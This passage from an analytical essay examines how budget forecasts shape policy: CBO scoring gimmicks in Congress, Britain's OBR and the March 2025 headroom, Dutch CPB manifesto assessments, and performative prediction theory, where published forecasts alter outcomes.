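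The Affordable Care Act also created CLASS (Community Living Assistance Services and Supports), a voluntary federal insurance program for long-term care, such as help with bathing and dressing. Enrollees generally had to pay premiums for five years before they could claim benefits. The program's score depended on the ten-year window and on cash accounting, which counts premiums as deficit reduction in the year the government receives them but doesn't count promised benefits until the government pays them.

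For the Senate's version, CBO (2009) projected $88 billion in premiums and $14 billion in benefits over 2010–2019. After administrative costs and some savings in Medicaid, the program would reduce deficits by $72 billion. The House version would reduce them by $102 billion. It also admitted nonworking spouses, whom CBO expected to be less healthy on average, so premiums had to be higher. This brought in more money by 2019 and gave the House version the better score, although it would lead to somewhat larger deficits from the third decade on.

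Even a well-funded program would have had this pattern. A private insurer invests its premiums and pays later claims partly from the interest. CLASS would have lent its premiums to the Treasury, and interest that one part of the government pays to another is not income for the government as a whole. CBO concluded that, on a cash basis, CLASS would inevitably add more to later deficits than it subtracted from earlier ones. That comparison slightly overstates the net increase in deficits, because the early premiums would also have reduced the government's interest payments, and scores leave out that saving.

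CBO made the problem public before Congress voted. In July 2009, CBO (2009) attributed a $58 billion saving from an earlier version chiefly to the five-year wait. It warned of large and growing deficits soon after the budget window unless officials adjusted the program. In November it projected that the revised versions would add tens of billions of dollars to deficits in each decade from the third onward. According to ThinkAdvisor (2009), Medicare's chief actuary, Richard Foster, expected the House version to pay out more than it collected by 2025 and saw a significant risk that it would be unsustainable.

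The administration came to share that worry, and in October 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services told Congress that it saw no viable way to start the program. *Community Living Assistance Services and Supports (CLASS)* (Colello and Mulvey, 2013) reports that the design closest to the law would have needed average premiums of $235 to $391 a month, while CBO had assumed $123. Healthy people would have had little reason to join at the higher price, and without them premiums would have had to rise again.

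By then the score had become an obstacle to repeal. AP (2011) reported that CLASS had counted as more than $80 billion of deficit reduction, so repealing it would have appeared to cost that much. Three days after the department's announcement, CBO's *The CLASS Long-Term Care Insurance Program* (2011) announced that the agency would now score repeal as having no budgetary effect. CLASS had never collected a premium when Congress repealed it in January 2013, in the same law that made most of the Bush tax cuts permanent.

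CLASS roughly doubled the deficit reduction that the law's sponsors could advertise, but the law did not need it to pass its budget test. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' paper *CLASS* points out that the law still reduced projected deficits by $73 billion without the program's $70 billion, and Congress had excluded CLASS from the pay-as-you-go totals. Supporters also wanted CLASS because Medicare and private health insurance cover little long-term care. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, which calls CLASS the foremost example of cynical gaming in the law, therefore goes too far in claiming that Democrats included it purely to manipulate the score.

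### A rule that never took effect

CBO could drop CLASS from its baseline because the administration had abandoned the program. A Medicare drug rule, however, stayed in the baseline for years without taking effect, and Congress repeatedly claimed savings from postponing it.

The Trump administration proposed the rule in January 2019 to restrict the rebates that drug makers pay in Medicare. Insurers use much of that money to hold down premiums, which the government subsidizes, so CBO expected the rule to increase federal spending by $177 billion over ten years. The estimate was very uncertain. One consulting firm's scenarios ranged from a saving of almost $100 billion to a cost of $139 billion.

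*A Timeline of the Medicare Rebate Rule Budget Gimmick*, from the National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, traces the rule's history. While the rule was only a proposal, CBO assumed a 50 percent chance that it would take effect and put half its cost in the baseline. The administration withdrew the proposal, revived it and made it final in November 2020. A final rule is part of current law, so CBO could then count its full cost. A court order later delayed the start until 2023. Once the cost was in the baseline, any bill that postponed or repealed the rule scored as saving money.

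| Bill | Effect on the rule | CBO's estimate of savings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure bill, November 2021 | Delay to 2026 | $50.8 billion | Became law |
| Build Back Better, November 2021 | Repeal | $142.6 billion | Passed only the House |
| Affordable Insulin Now Act, March 2022 | Delay to 2027 | $20.4 billion | Passed only the House |
| Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, June 2022 | Delay to 2027 | $20.9 billion | Became law |
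| Inflation Reduction Act, July 2022 draft | Repeal | $122.2 billion | Congress changed repeal to a delay |

The final version of the Inflation Reduction Act delayed the rule to 2032. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRA Changes Could Erase $500 Billion of Long-Term Savings* estimated that repeal would have saved about $550 billion through 2042 and that the delay would save less than $150 billion. But the budget window ended in 2031, so the score should have shown about the same savings for the delay as for repeal. The delay also left Congress free to postpone the rule again and claim more savings. If the last delay scored close to $122 billion, Congress offset a total of about $190 billion of other costs by repeatedly postponing a rule that had never taken effect.

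All of this was public. CBO published separate figures for the delays, so readers could subtract them. KFF Health News' *2+2=?* explained the arithmetic while the infrastructure bill was still before Congress, and reported that the rule would probably be canceled anyway. The Biden administration could have canceled it through normal rulemaking, but CBO would then have taken the cost out of the baseline, as it did with CLASS, and Congress would have lost the offset. That gave the administration and its allies in Congress a reason to keep an unwanted rule.

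### Choosing the baseline

With the rebate rule, lawmakers used a cost that was already in the baseline, but in 2025 Senate Republicans changed the baseline itself. Like the 2001 law, the 2017 tax law had end dates, and many of its cuts were due to expire after 2025. Extending them would therefore have scored as a very large cost against CBO's usual current-law baseline.

The 2025 budget resolution authorized the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee to adjust the baseline for current tax policy. Lindsey Graham, the chairman, who had asked for the second Build Back Better estimate, had 26 provisions of the 2017 law treated as permanent, so extending them was scored as costing nothing. On June 28, CBO (2025) estimated that the Senate bill would reduce deficits by $508 billion over 2025–2034 against this current-policy baseline. The next day, it estimated that the bill would add $3.3 trillion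 to deficits against current law. Bloomberg Government (2025) reported both results.

The two estimates of the same bill were about $3.8 trillion apart. The choice of baseline also determined whether the bill met the Byrd rule. Senator Jeff Merkley, the committee's senior Democrat, asked CBO about the finance title, which contained the tax cuts. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* (2025) estimated that, compared with current law, the title would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits through 2034 and raise them in later years too. Compared with the Senate's baseline, it would reduce deficits by $0.3 trillion and would not raise them after 2034. Using the Senate's baseline, Republicans could make the cuts permanent with a simple majority.

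Congressional leaders had influenced the choice of baseline before. In 2017, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center, CBO scored the House Republican health bill against its projections from March 2016, although it had newer ones from January 2017. The older projections had 18 million people buying insurance on the Affordable Care Act's exchanges in 2026, compared with 13 million in the newer ones. Both were current-law baselines, however. Fortune (2025) called the use of a current-policy baseline in reconciliation unprecedented.

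There is a reasonable case for a current-policy baseline. A household whose tax rate stays the same does not experience a tax cut, and CBO already assumes that most large spending programs will continue after they expire. Graham's two requests were consistent in one respect, since both assumed that Congress would renew temporary policies. He applied that assumption to the Democrats' bill in 2021, which made the bill look more expensive, and to the baseline in 2025, which made his own party's bill look cheaper.

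Because the scoring convention changed between 2017 and 2025, neither score used to enforce the Senate's rules included the cost of the tax cuts after 2025. Under the current-law convention, Congress counts the cost of a temporary tax cut in stages, adding to the total with each extension. Under a consistent current-policy convention, it would count the full ten-year cost when it first passed the cut. The 2017 score left out the years after 2025 because the cuts were due to end, and the Senate's official 2025 score left out the same years because its baseline already included the continued cuts.

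The 2025 law also had new temporary provisions. The Senate counted their costs only until their end dates, although it had disregarded the end dates of older provisions. American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, reported CBO's estimate that making ten of the new provisions permanent would add $858 billion to deficits, for a total of about $5 trillion with interest.

President Trump signed the law on July 4, 2025. CBO (2025) estimated that it would add $3.4 trillion to deficits through 2034, relative to current law and not counting interest. Under the pay-as-you-go law, this should have triggered automatic spending cuts. House Budget Committee Democrats warned in *CBO Confirms the Republicans’ Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit* that Medicare alone would lose half a trillion dollars. But Congress set the pay-as-you-go balances to zero in a later spending law, and White House (2026)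 confirmed that no cuts were required.

### Separating gaming from improvement

In Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at middle age*, Joyce welcomes bills that exactly meet their budget targets as a product of the back-and-forth in Congress, though after cases like these such close matches may look suspicious. The final days of work on the Affordable Care Act partly support his view. Democratic leaders spent a week negotiating with CBO to reach their target for deficit reduction, PBS reported, and part of the new savings came from changes to student loans. Those changes ended federal subsidies to private lenders, so the government did stop paying them, whatever the sponsors' motive.

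A useful test therefore has to ignore motive and compare how much a change to a bill improved its score with how much it would improve the government's finances over the life of the policy. Estimating the second amount requires the best available forecast of what Congress and federal agencies will do. If the two amounts are similar, the change is an improvement, even if its sponsor cared only about the score. If the improvement in finances is much smaller than the improvement in the score, the difference is gaming.

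The first delay of the drug-rebate rule improved the infrastructure bill's score by $50.8 billion, but the real saving depended on how likely the rule was to take effect without the delay. At the 50 percent chance that CBO assumes for proposed rules, the expected saving would be about $25 billion, and at 10 percent it would be about $5 billion. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because the administration did not want the rule and could cancel it. If the chance was 10 percent, about nine-tenths of the scored saving came from gaming the score.

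Build Back Better's child tax credit is harder to judge because the answer depends on a forecast of what Congress would have done later. Ending the larger credit after 2022 improved the bill's score by about $1.4 trillion compared with making it permanent. If Congress had let the larger credit lapse, the saving would have been real, and families would have lost the money. If Congress had renewed it every year without paying for it, nearly all of the saving would have existed only in the score. With offsets, renewal would not have raised the deficit, but taxpayers or other programs would have covered the cost. Congress did let the earlier expansion lapse, so the end date was probably less of a trick than the delay of the rebate rule. But the sponsors clearly wanted the larger credit to last longer than the bill provided.

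The test uses what forecasters could reasonably expect at the time, because a score can turn out badly wrong without any gaming. In 2022, CBO projected that the Inflation Reduction Act's three main drug provisions would reduce deficits by $129 billion through 2031. In 2026, it reported that it expects them to increase deficits. Price negotiations and new rebates saved less than CBO had projected, and a more generous drug benefit cost much more as people used more medicine. CLASS also failed to deliver its projected savings, but CBO had described the later deficits in letters before Congress voted.

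## Comparisons with Britain and the Netherlands

All the cases so far come from Congress, so they can't show whether drafters adapt to forecasts in general or only to congressional procedures. Britain and the Netherlands help to separate these two explanations. Politicians in both countries take an independent forecaster's figures seriously, but the British government can pass or fail a test based on those figures, while Dutch parties that submit their plans before an election face no such test.

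Parliament established the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2011 to forecast the British economy and public finances. Its forecasts are the government's official ones. Only the Dutch bureau CPB and a Belgian counterpart have the same responsibility, according to *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by Parliament's Treasury Committee. The chancellor of the exchequer, Britain's finance minister, has no rival official forecast to use, whereas an American president can rely on OMB's figures instead of CBO's.

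The OBR examines the package of taxes and spending that the chancellor is preparing, whereas CBO mostly scores bills that members of Congress write. Government departments draft an estimate for each measure. The OBR questions it, often asks for changes, and then decides whether to certify it as "reasonable and central." The OBR includes a policy's effects on the wider economy in its main forecast if it finds good evidence that they will be large and lasting, while CBO's conventional estimates leave them out.

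Finally, the OBR judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules, which the chancellor sets and can change. The main rule in 2025 required revenue to cover day-to-day spending, but not investment, by the financial year 2029–30. Headroom is the margin by which the government is forecast to meet such a rule.

### Britain in March 2025

In her October 2024 Budget, Chancellor Rachel Reeves left herself £9.9 billion of headroom against her fiscal rule. She had promised only one major budget event a year, so her statement the following March was supposed to be a routine update. But interest rates rose over the winter, and the OBR's new forecast showed a £4.1 billion deficit instead of a surplus, which meant Reeves would miss her rule without new measures.

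The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) lists the dates on which forecasts and decisions passed between the OBR and the Treasury.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 21 | The OBR sent Reeves its first economic forecast |
| February 4 | It sent a note on its first forecast of the public finances |
| February 19 | It sent a summary of its second |
| February 24 | It sent its last economic forecast without new policies |
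| March 5 | The Treasury sent an initial package of measures |
| March 10 | The OBR sent Reeves an early estimate of the package's effects |
| March 12 | The Treasury settled the measures that would affect the economic forecast |
| March 17 | The OBR sent its final economic forecast |
| March 18 | It sent a near-final forecast of the public finances; ministers announced the welfare package |
| March 19 | The Treasury sent its final decisions |
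| March 21 | The OBR completed its forecast |
| March 26 | Reeves gave the Spring Statement |

The welfare package had three main parts. Ministers planned a stricter test for personal independence payment (PIP), which helps people with the extra costs of a disability. They also planned to halve new claimants' health supplement in universal credit, the main means-tested benefit. In return, they would raise universal credit's basic rate.

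If nobody changed their behavior, the stricter PIP test would take the main part of the benefit from 1.5 million people and save £7.9 billion in 2029–30. But the OBR expected many of those people to qualify after all, because the test relies heavily on assessors' judgment and on what claimants report about themselves, and unsuccessful claimants can appeal. It therefore lowered its estimate of the number losing the payment to 800,000 and roughly halved its estimate of the saving.

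Ministers then cut further. In a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Treasury said it had changed two measures "in response to feedback" from the OBR. The basic rate of universal credit would reach £106 a week in 2029–30 instead of £107, and the halved health supplement would stay frozen for new claimants instead of rising with prices. Both changes came after the welfare announcement on March 18, and the OBR received the final decisions on March 19, so the Treasury apparently made the changes in about a day.

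Those two changes were worth roughly half a billion pounds a year. Taking £1 a week from more than 6.5 million families saves about £340 million. The freeze saves about £5 a week on each of about 800,000 new claimants, which adds around £200 million. The OBR's deadline for certifying estimates had passed, so it used the government's own figures for both measures.

Press reports disagree about how far the OBR's estimate of the savings fell short of the £5 billion that ministers had expected. *Chancellor Rachel Reeves expected to announce further welfare cuts in spring statement* (2025), a Sky News report carried by Gold Radio, puts the original package at £3.4 billion and the extra cuts at £500 million. Public Finance's *Reeves goes big on ‘fiscal responsibility’* (2025) gives £3.4 billion as the final saving after the cost of helping claimants find work. The second account fits the OBR's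 figures better. The final package saved £4.8 billion before that cost, so without the extra cuts it would have saved about £4.3 billion. The shortfall was therefore probably closer to £0.7 billion than to £1.6 billion.

The government filled the rest of the gap with lower day-to-day spending by departments, some extra tax revenue, and planning reforms that the OBR expected to increase housebuilding and economic growth. Altogether, the measures improved the 2029–30 balance by £14.0 billion, which returned headroom to £9.9 billion. Paul Johnson, then director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, calculated in *Spring Statement 2025* that the October and March headroom figures were within £2 million of each other and found it "hard to believe this is a fluke" (Johnson, 2025).

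### How the rule influenced the package

Defense spending shows how the rule could influence a policy's design. Reeves cut foreign aid to pay for more defense. Johnson pointed out that £3.2 billion of the aid cut was day-to-day spending, but only £0.6 billion of the defense increase was. The rest was investment, which the rule does not count, so the switch added £2.6 billion to headroom while barely changing total spending. More than 90 percent of the extra defense money went to investment, compared with about 35 percent of the existing defense budget. Johnson accepted that this might be right militarily, but asked whether the rule had influenced the choice.

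The cut to departments' day-to-day budgets also fell mainly in the year to which the rule applied, rising from £1.2 billion in 2028–29 to £3.6 billion in 2029–30. Departments did not yet have detailed budgets for the later year, and Johnson expected the government to restore the money when it set them. Meanwhile, total borrowing up to 2029–30 was nearly £50 billion higher than the OBR had forecast in October. A British government that needs to meet a rule in one year can therefore time its measures to do so, much as American sponsors use the end of the budget window.

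Governments can also benefit from leaving plans vague, because the OBR does not estimate a policy's effect until the government specifies it. Ministers had promised an extra payment to new claimants with the most severe lifelong conditions, which would reduce the savings from the welfare package. They had not decided how much to pay or who would qualify, so the £4.8 billion savings estimate excluded this cost. Richard Hughes, who then chaired the OBR, told members of Parliament that governments had sometimes kept policies vague as a strategy. There is no evidence that ministers did so here, and they were still working out several parts of the reforms.

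There is some evidence that the OBR's methods also affect ordinary policy work. Care England's *The UKs fiscal framework* (2025) summarizes comments that two economists, Zaranko and Miller, made to a House of Lords inquiry. Zaranko said that the emphasis on OBR scoring favors policies with measurable economic effects over smaller or more innovative reforms. Miller said officials spend too much time gaming the scores. Their comments resemble what American drafters told Gluck and Bressman, though they come from two outside observers rather than 137 people who do the drafting.

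The £1 reduction in universal credit was not gaming by the test in the previous section, because families would really receive less. But the size of the cut depended on a gap in a forecast for four years ahead, and just the day before, ministers had thought £107 was the right amount.

### Whether to blame the forecaster or the rule

*Rachel Reeves's spring statement 2025* (2025), by the Institute for Government, a think tank, called this the wrong way to make fiscal policy. It noted that the change in the forecast was about average for the period since 2010, and that the government had responded by rushing through complicated welfare changes and sending them to the OBR too late for a full assessment. Johnson thought the original welfare cuts were defensible, but that adding to them a week later just to hit a target risked discrediting the reform.

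Both institutes criticized the government for leaving so little headroom, and Johnson said the OBR was not at fault. Hughes made the same argument at a Treasury Committee hearing on April 1, transcribed in *Spring Statement 2025* (2025), saying that chancellors choose their rules, their policies and how much headroom to leave. The £14 billion change was only about 1 percent of annual taxes and spending, but the margin was so small that the change required a response. Asked whether the Treasury had aimed for exactly £9.9 billion, Hughes said the committee would have to ask the Treasury, but added that the Treasury knows how the OBR's models respond to each kind of measure.

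Hughes had an interest in placing responsibility with chancellors, but the figures support him. Since 2010, chancellors have left an average of £31.3 billion of headroom, more than three times what Reeves left. A £14 billion change would have used less than half of that. The OBR's role stayed much the same over those years, so it can't by itself explain why policy became more sensitive to small changes in the forecast.

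The pass-or-fail rule also made a small change in the government's chance of meeting it look decisive. The OBR put that chance at 54 percent after the March measures. Without them, it would have been about 48 percent, assuming forecast errors follow a bell curve centered on the forecast. The measures, worth £14 billion, moved the forecast from a fail to a pass but raised the chance of meeting the rule by only about six percentage points.

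A margin this small is unlikely to last. That autumn, the Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated that a chancellor with £10 billion of headroom had a two-in-three chance of meeting the borrowing rule at the next forecast without new measures, but only a one-in-five chance of doing so at every forecast for three years.

Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, blames the system of forecasts and rules as a whole. He argues that the gap between a five-year forecast and a target will always vary randomly, so a government that responds to it is responding to noise. He says governments usually adjust the investment budget in response, because cutting running costs is hard. In March 2025, however, planned investment rose and the government cut benefits and day-to-day spending instead. The rule in force covered day-to-day spending but not investment, so its design seems to affect which budgets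 a government cuts.

Even a pass-or-fail rule does not always make governments fully offset a worse forecast. The OBR looked at 15 occasions since 2010 when its borrowing forecast worsened, and governments fully made up the difference on only five. When forecasts improved, governments almost always spent at least some of the gain. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee warned, according to WiredGov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026), that governments can also meet the current debt target by promising action they never take.

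### What became of the cuts and the OBR

The largest welfare saving never happened. In July 2025, facing a revolt by its own MPs, the government removed the stricter PIP test from its bill, although Parliament passed the lower health supplement for new claimants. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated that recent reversals on social security would add £6 billion to borrowing in 2029–30, more than the March package was supposed to save. Ministers had tried to pass the cuts, so this was not gaming either. But a measure that ministers put together quickly to meet a target may have little support in Parliament.

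Hughes resigned in December 2025, after outsiders gained early access to an OBR report. The Treasury Committee approved economist Jonathan Haskel as the new chair in July 2026. The OBR still publishes two forecasts a year, but it now checks only once a year whether the government is meeting its fiscal rules. In Parallel Parliament's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a record of a Commons debate, a minister said this change followed advice from the International Monetary Fund and would make policy more stable.

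The OBR otherwise kept its role. The Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) rejected calls for fundamental reform and recommended an additional ten-year forecast that would not count toward the fiscal rules. Headroom was also larger by then. In October 2026 the OBR reported that conflict in the Middle East had cut it by more than £8 billion, leaving £15 billion, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). A cut of that size would have used up most of the headroom Reeves left in 2024.

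### Dutch election manifestos

Like the OBR, CPB, the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, produces official forecasts. Since 1986 it has also assessed parties' election manifestos, which neither CBO nor the OBR does. Parties can choose to submit their proposals before an election, and CPB publishes the estimated effects on the budget, the economy and household incomes side by side. No law prevents a party from carrying out a plan with poor estimated effects.

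The first assessment covered three parties in 25 pages. The tenth, published in March 2021, covered ten parties and 1,457 measures in 370 pages, and CPB completed it in three months. CPB reviewed that edition in *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink, 2022), interviewing seven parties, five ministries, four journalists and three outside experts. The review includes a good deal of criticism, even though CPB was judging its own work.

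CPB normally requires proposals to be permanent, so a party can't improve its result by scheduling a popular program to end after two years, a common practice in Congress. CPB allows exceptions for measures that are temporary by nature, and in 2021 it also let parties count up to €20 billion of one-off measures as an alternative to a national investment fund. Parties complained that these exceptions were unclear. One party left out a temporary measure because it thought the rules excluded it, then learned that CPB had accepted the same measure from another party.

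This is a rare documented case of a forecaster's rules removing an option from a plan. The party left the measure out without asking for an estimate, because it had misread a convention.

CPB also checks whether proposals are legal and practical. Parties said CPB was sometimes too cautious and excluded measures or accepted only weaker versions, while ministries said it was sometimes too lenient. CPB influences the options more directly through studies that describe about 550 possible measures and their effects. More than a third of these measures appeared in the 2021 assessment. Some parties may have found new ideas in the studies, while others may only have looked up measures they already favored.

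Several of the people CPB interviewed worried about parties gaming its models. CPB replied that tailoring a plan to the models is not necessarily bad, because a plan that scores better is a better plan if the models describe the economy well. It is a problem when a party exploits an unrealistic feature of a model. CPB says it looks for such weaknesses and corrects them, and that this is why it now describes long-term effects in words and arrows instead of numbers.

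That defense works only if the models also cover everything that matters. In 2021 CPB counted the cost of education and science but not their possible benefits. It also recorded some health measures as having no effect on the budget because it could not estimate one. A party that tailored its plan to those figures would have had reason to spend less on education, even if every number in the assessment was correct. This is the same problem as in the American preschool example, and correcting a model's unrealistic features would not solve it.

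The interviews also raised the concern that parties sometimes submit measures they don't really support or hold back ones they do. CPB thinks journalists, party members and parties' concern for their reputation limit this. One way to check is to compare the plans parties submitted with what they did in government. Wimar Bolhuis's doctoral thesis, *Van woord tot akkoord*, makes a similar comparison, between CPB's assessments of manifestos and its assessments of the coalition agreements that followed, from 1986 to 2017. It covers spending, taxes, household incomes and the wider economy.

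Bolhuis found that most choices in the coalition agreements were in line with the manifestos, but there were clear exceptions. Governments generally planned to spend more than the manifestos had proposed, except on education. They also planned higher taxes, mainly for households, while companies received tax relief. People on low incomes and benefits did better than the manifestos implied, and those on middle and high incomes did worse.

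The broad match suggests that parties don't write manifestos mainly for show. The exceptions are harder to interpret, because parties may have presented themselves as thriftier than they intended to be, or may have spent more to reach agreement with coalition partners. The thesis can't show how CPB affected the manifestos, because it has no comparable manifestos that parties wrote without expecting an assessment.

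Parties can decline to be assessed, and three of those that CPB approached in 2021 did. Pieter Omtzigt, a prominent member of parliament, had argued that tailoring policies to estimates of household purchasing power makes them too complicated. His party, New Social Contract, founded in 2023, did not submit its manifesto to CPB for that year's election. This fits his criticism, but the party was only three months old and also had little time to prepare. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom declined in both 2023 and 2025, and still won the most seats in 2023.

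### The forecast, the rule and the publicity

The three countries combine forecasts with different consequences.

| | United States | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose plans the forecaster assesses | Congress's | The government's | Those of parties that volunteer |
| Pass-or-fail rule | Yes, in law and in Congress's procedures | Yes, chosen by the chancellor | None for manifestos |
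| Estimates before publication | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some large proposals |
| What the public sees | The score of a bill | The forecast and the headroom | A comparison of the parties |

The Dutch case shows that politicians adapt their plans to a forecaster even without a pass-or-fail rule. Dutch parties mostly have publicity at stake, along with the use of CPB's figures in coalition talks. These stakes seem to be enough to make parties tailor their plans and, in at least one case, drop a measure. But they may have less effect than a rule would, since some parties don't take part at all.

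A pass-or-fail rule appears to make policymakers adjust their plans more precisely and more urgently. Reeves restored her headroom to within £2 million of its earlier level, and American senators set their minimums for health insurers at exactly the levels CBO had cleared. Dutch parties have no such threshold to meet, so although they may want a better result than their rivals, they have no reason to rewrite a benefit overnight because an estimate came in £0.7 billion short.

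In all three countries, politicians who see an early private estimate know that a published figure or a formal test will follow, so these cases don't show how they would treat a forecast that had no consequences. The countries also differ in many other ways, such as how often parties govern in coalitions, so we can't calculate how much of the effect comes from the forecast and how much from the rule. The best evidence on the rule's role comes from Britain, where the forecaster's job hardly changed but policy became more sensitive to its forecasts as chancellors left smaller margins for meeting the rule.

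## Theory of feedback: when a forecast changes the outcome

American, British and Dutch politicians mostly reacted to forecasts by changing their proposals. A published forecast can also change the event it is about, and the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in the 1920s that this made economic forecasting impossible. He had spent time at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was looking for regular patterns in the economy, and in 1928 he published a book attacking such work. *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014) recounts that Morgenstern thought the economy too complex for regular patterns. His other objection would apply even to a forecaster with perfect data. Any widely accepted forecast, he wrote, "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure."

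Suppose a trusted forecaster announces that grain prices will fall in the spring. Farmers sell early, and prices fall in the winter instead. If the forecaster expects this and announces a winter fall, farmers will react to that announcement too. Morgenstern compared the problem to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each tries to guess what the other will do. He thought the problem was worse in an economy, because it involves far more than two people. He used the comparison again in the 1944 book on game theory that he wrote with the mathematician John von Neumann.

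### Why some published forecasts can come true

The chain of reactions does not have to go on forever, as two papers showed in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices. Herbert Simon studied elections, where voters may shift toward the leader or the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, simplify the argument the two papers share. A prediction that the forecaster keeps private has no effect on events, but a public one may. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon asked whether any public prediction equals the outcome it brings about.

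Simon's argument can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The forecast equals the outcome at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve shows the outcome for each possible forecast. It starts on the left edge, which is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which is on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecaster who publishes the forecast at that point will be right.

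For example, suppose a candidate would win 55 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 percent. If a pollster publishes the private forecast of 55 percent, the candidate will win only 52.5 percent. The pollster can instead publish an accurate forecast of 53.3 percent, because the candidate's share will then fall to 53.3 percent.

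This answers Morgenstern's claim that a correct public forecast is impossible in principle, but it doesn't help the pollster much in practice. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know exactly how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If voters in the example reacted half as strongly, the correct forecast would be 54. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

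The argument also requires a smooth reaction, and a pass-or-fail budget rule can produce a sudden one. For example, a government might be heading for a £4 billion shortfall against its rule. If the published forecast shows a shortfall, the chancellor announces measures that leave £10 billion of headroom, and otherwise does nothing. Any forecast of a shortfall therefore leads to £10 billion of headroom, and any other forecast leads to a £4 billion shortfall. No published number comes true, because the curve of outcomes against forecasts jumps over the diagonal at zero.

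Britain avoids this problem because the OBR and the Treasury go through the early rounds of the forecast in private, so the published forecast already includes the chancellor's response.

### A model that changes its own data

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem much later, because their standard theory excluded it. In supervised learning, a developer trains a model on past examples, each of which pairs features, such as a loan applicant's income, with an outcome, such as whether the applicant defaulted. The theory assumes that new examples will come from the same distribution as the past ones, whatever the model predicts.

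*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome it predicts. In its example, a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Developers see these effects as a puzzling change in their data and usually respond by retraining the model on newer examples.

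In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, θ stands for the settings that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of examples that arises once someone puts that model to use. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures the model's error on an example z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a developer can reduce this risk either by fitting the data better or by changing the data. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the first model produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, when each is measured on the data it produces.

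A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Each year a rating firm publishes a single forecast, f, of the probability that a start-up will survive the year, and it applies to thousands of similar start-ups. Investors and customers act on the forecast, so the actual probability of survival becomes

0.5 + 0.6(f − 0.5)

Raising the forecast by ten points therefore raises survival by six. The firm doesn't know this formula. It begins by forecasting that 100 percent of the start-ups will survive, and 80 percent do. It then retrains by adopting last year's survival rate as its new forecast. When it forecasts 80 percent, 68 percent survive, and when it then forecasts 68 percent, 60.8 percent survive. After ten rounds of retraining, its forecast is about 50.3 percent. If the forecast reaches 50 percent, exactly half the start-ups survive and retraining changes nothing. This is the performatively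 stable forecast, and also the point where Simon's curve would cross the diagonal.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way under a condition with three parts. The first is the sensitivity, ε, which limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The second, γ, measures how steeply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting. The third, β, limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

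ε < γ/β

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by εβ/γ at most. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε only has to be below 1. In the start-up example it is 0.6, and the forecast's distance from 0.5 shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.18 and 0.108.

Stronger reactions can prevent convergence. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the chance that a side road will be clear, and drivers respond by turning onto the road, so that each ten-point rise in the forecast lowers the real chance by 15 points, within the limits of 0 and 1. If the first forecast is 0.6, repeated retraining produces forecasts of 0.35, 0.725 and 0.1625, then alternates between 1 and 0. A forecast of 0.5 would be stable, but retraining from 0.6 never reaches it.

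### When accuracy rewards steering

In the start-up example, retraining leads the firm to the least accurate forecast it could make. A forecast of 0.5 is off by 0.5 for every start-up, so its squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 1 is right for the 80 percent that survive and off by 1 for the other 20 percent, so its average squared error is 0.20.

This happens because the expected error has two parts, one from miscalibration and one from uncertainty about whether each start-up will survive. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. The uncertainty about each start-up would remain even if the forecast matched the survival rate exactly.

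| Forecast | Start-ups that survive | Error from miscalibration | Error from uncertainty | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Raising the forecast from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.04 to the firm's expected squared error through miscalibration but removes 0.09 through lower uncertainty, because the start-ups' outcomes become more alike. An honest forecast would minimize the expected error if it had no effect on survival, but here the firm does better with a forecast that it knows to be 20 points too high.

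Forecasting 0 is as accurate as forecasting 1, but 20 percent of the start-ups survive when the firm forecasts 0, compared with 80 percent when it forecasts 1. Anyone who judged the firm on accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer either forecast.

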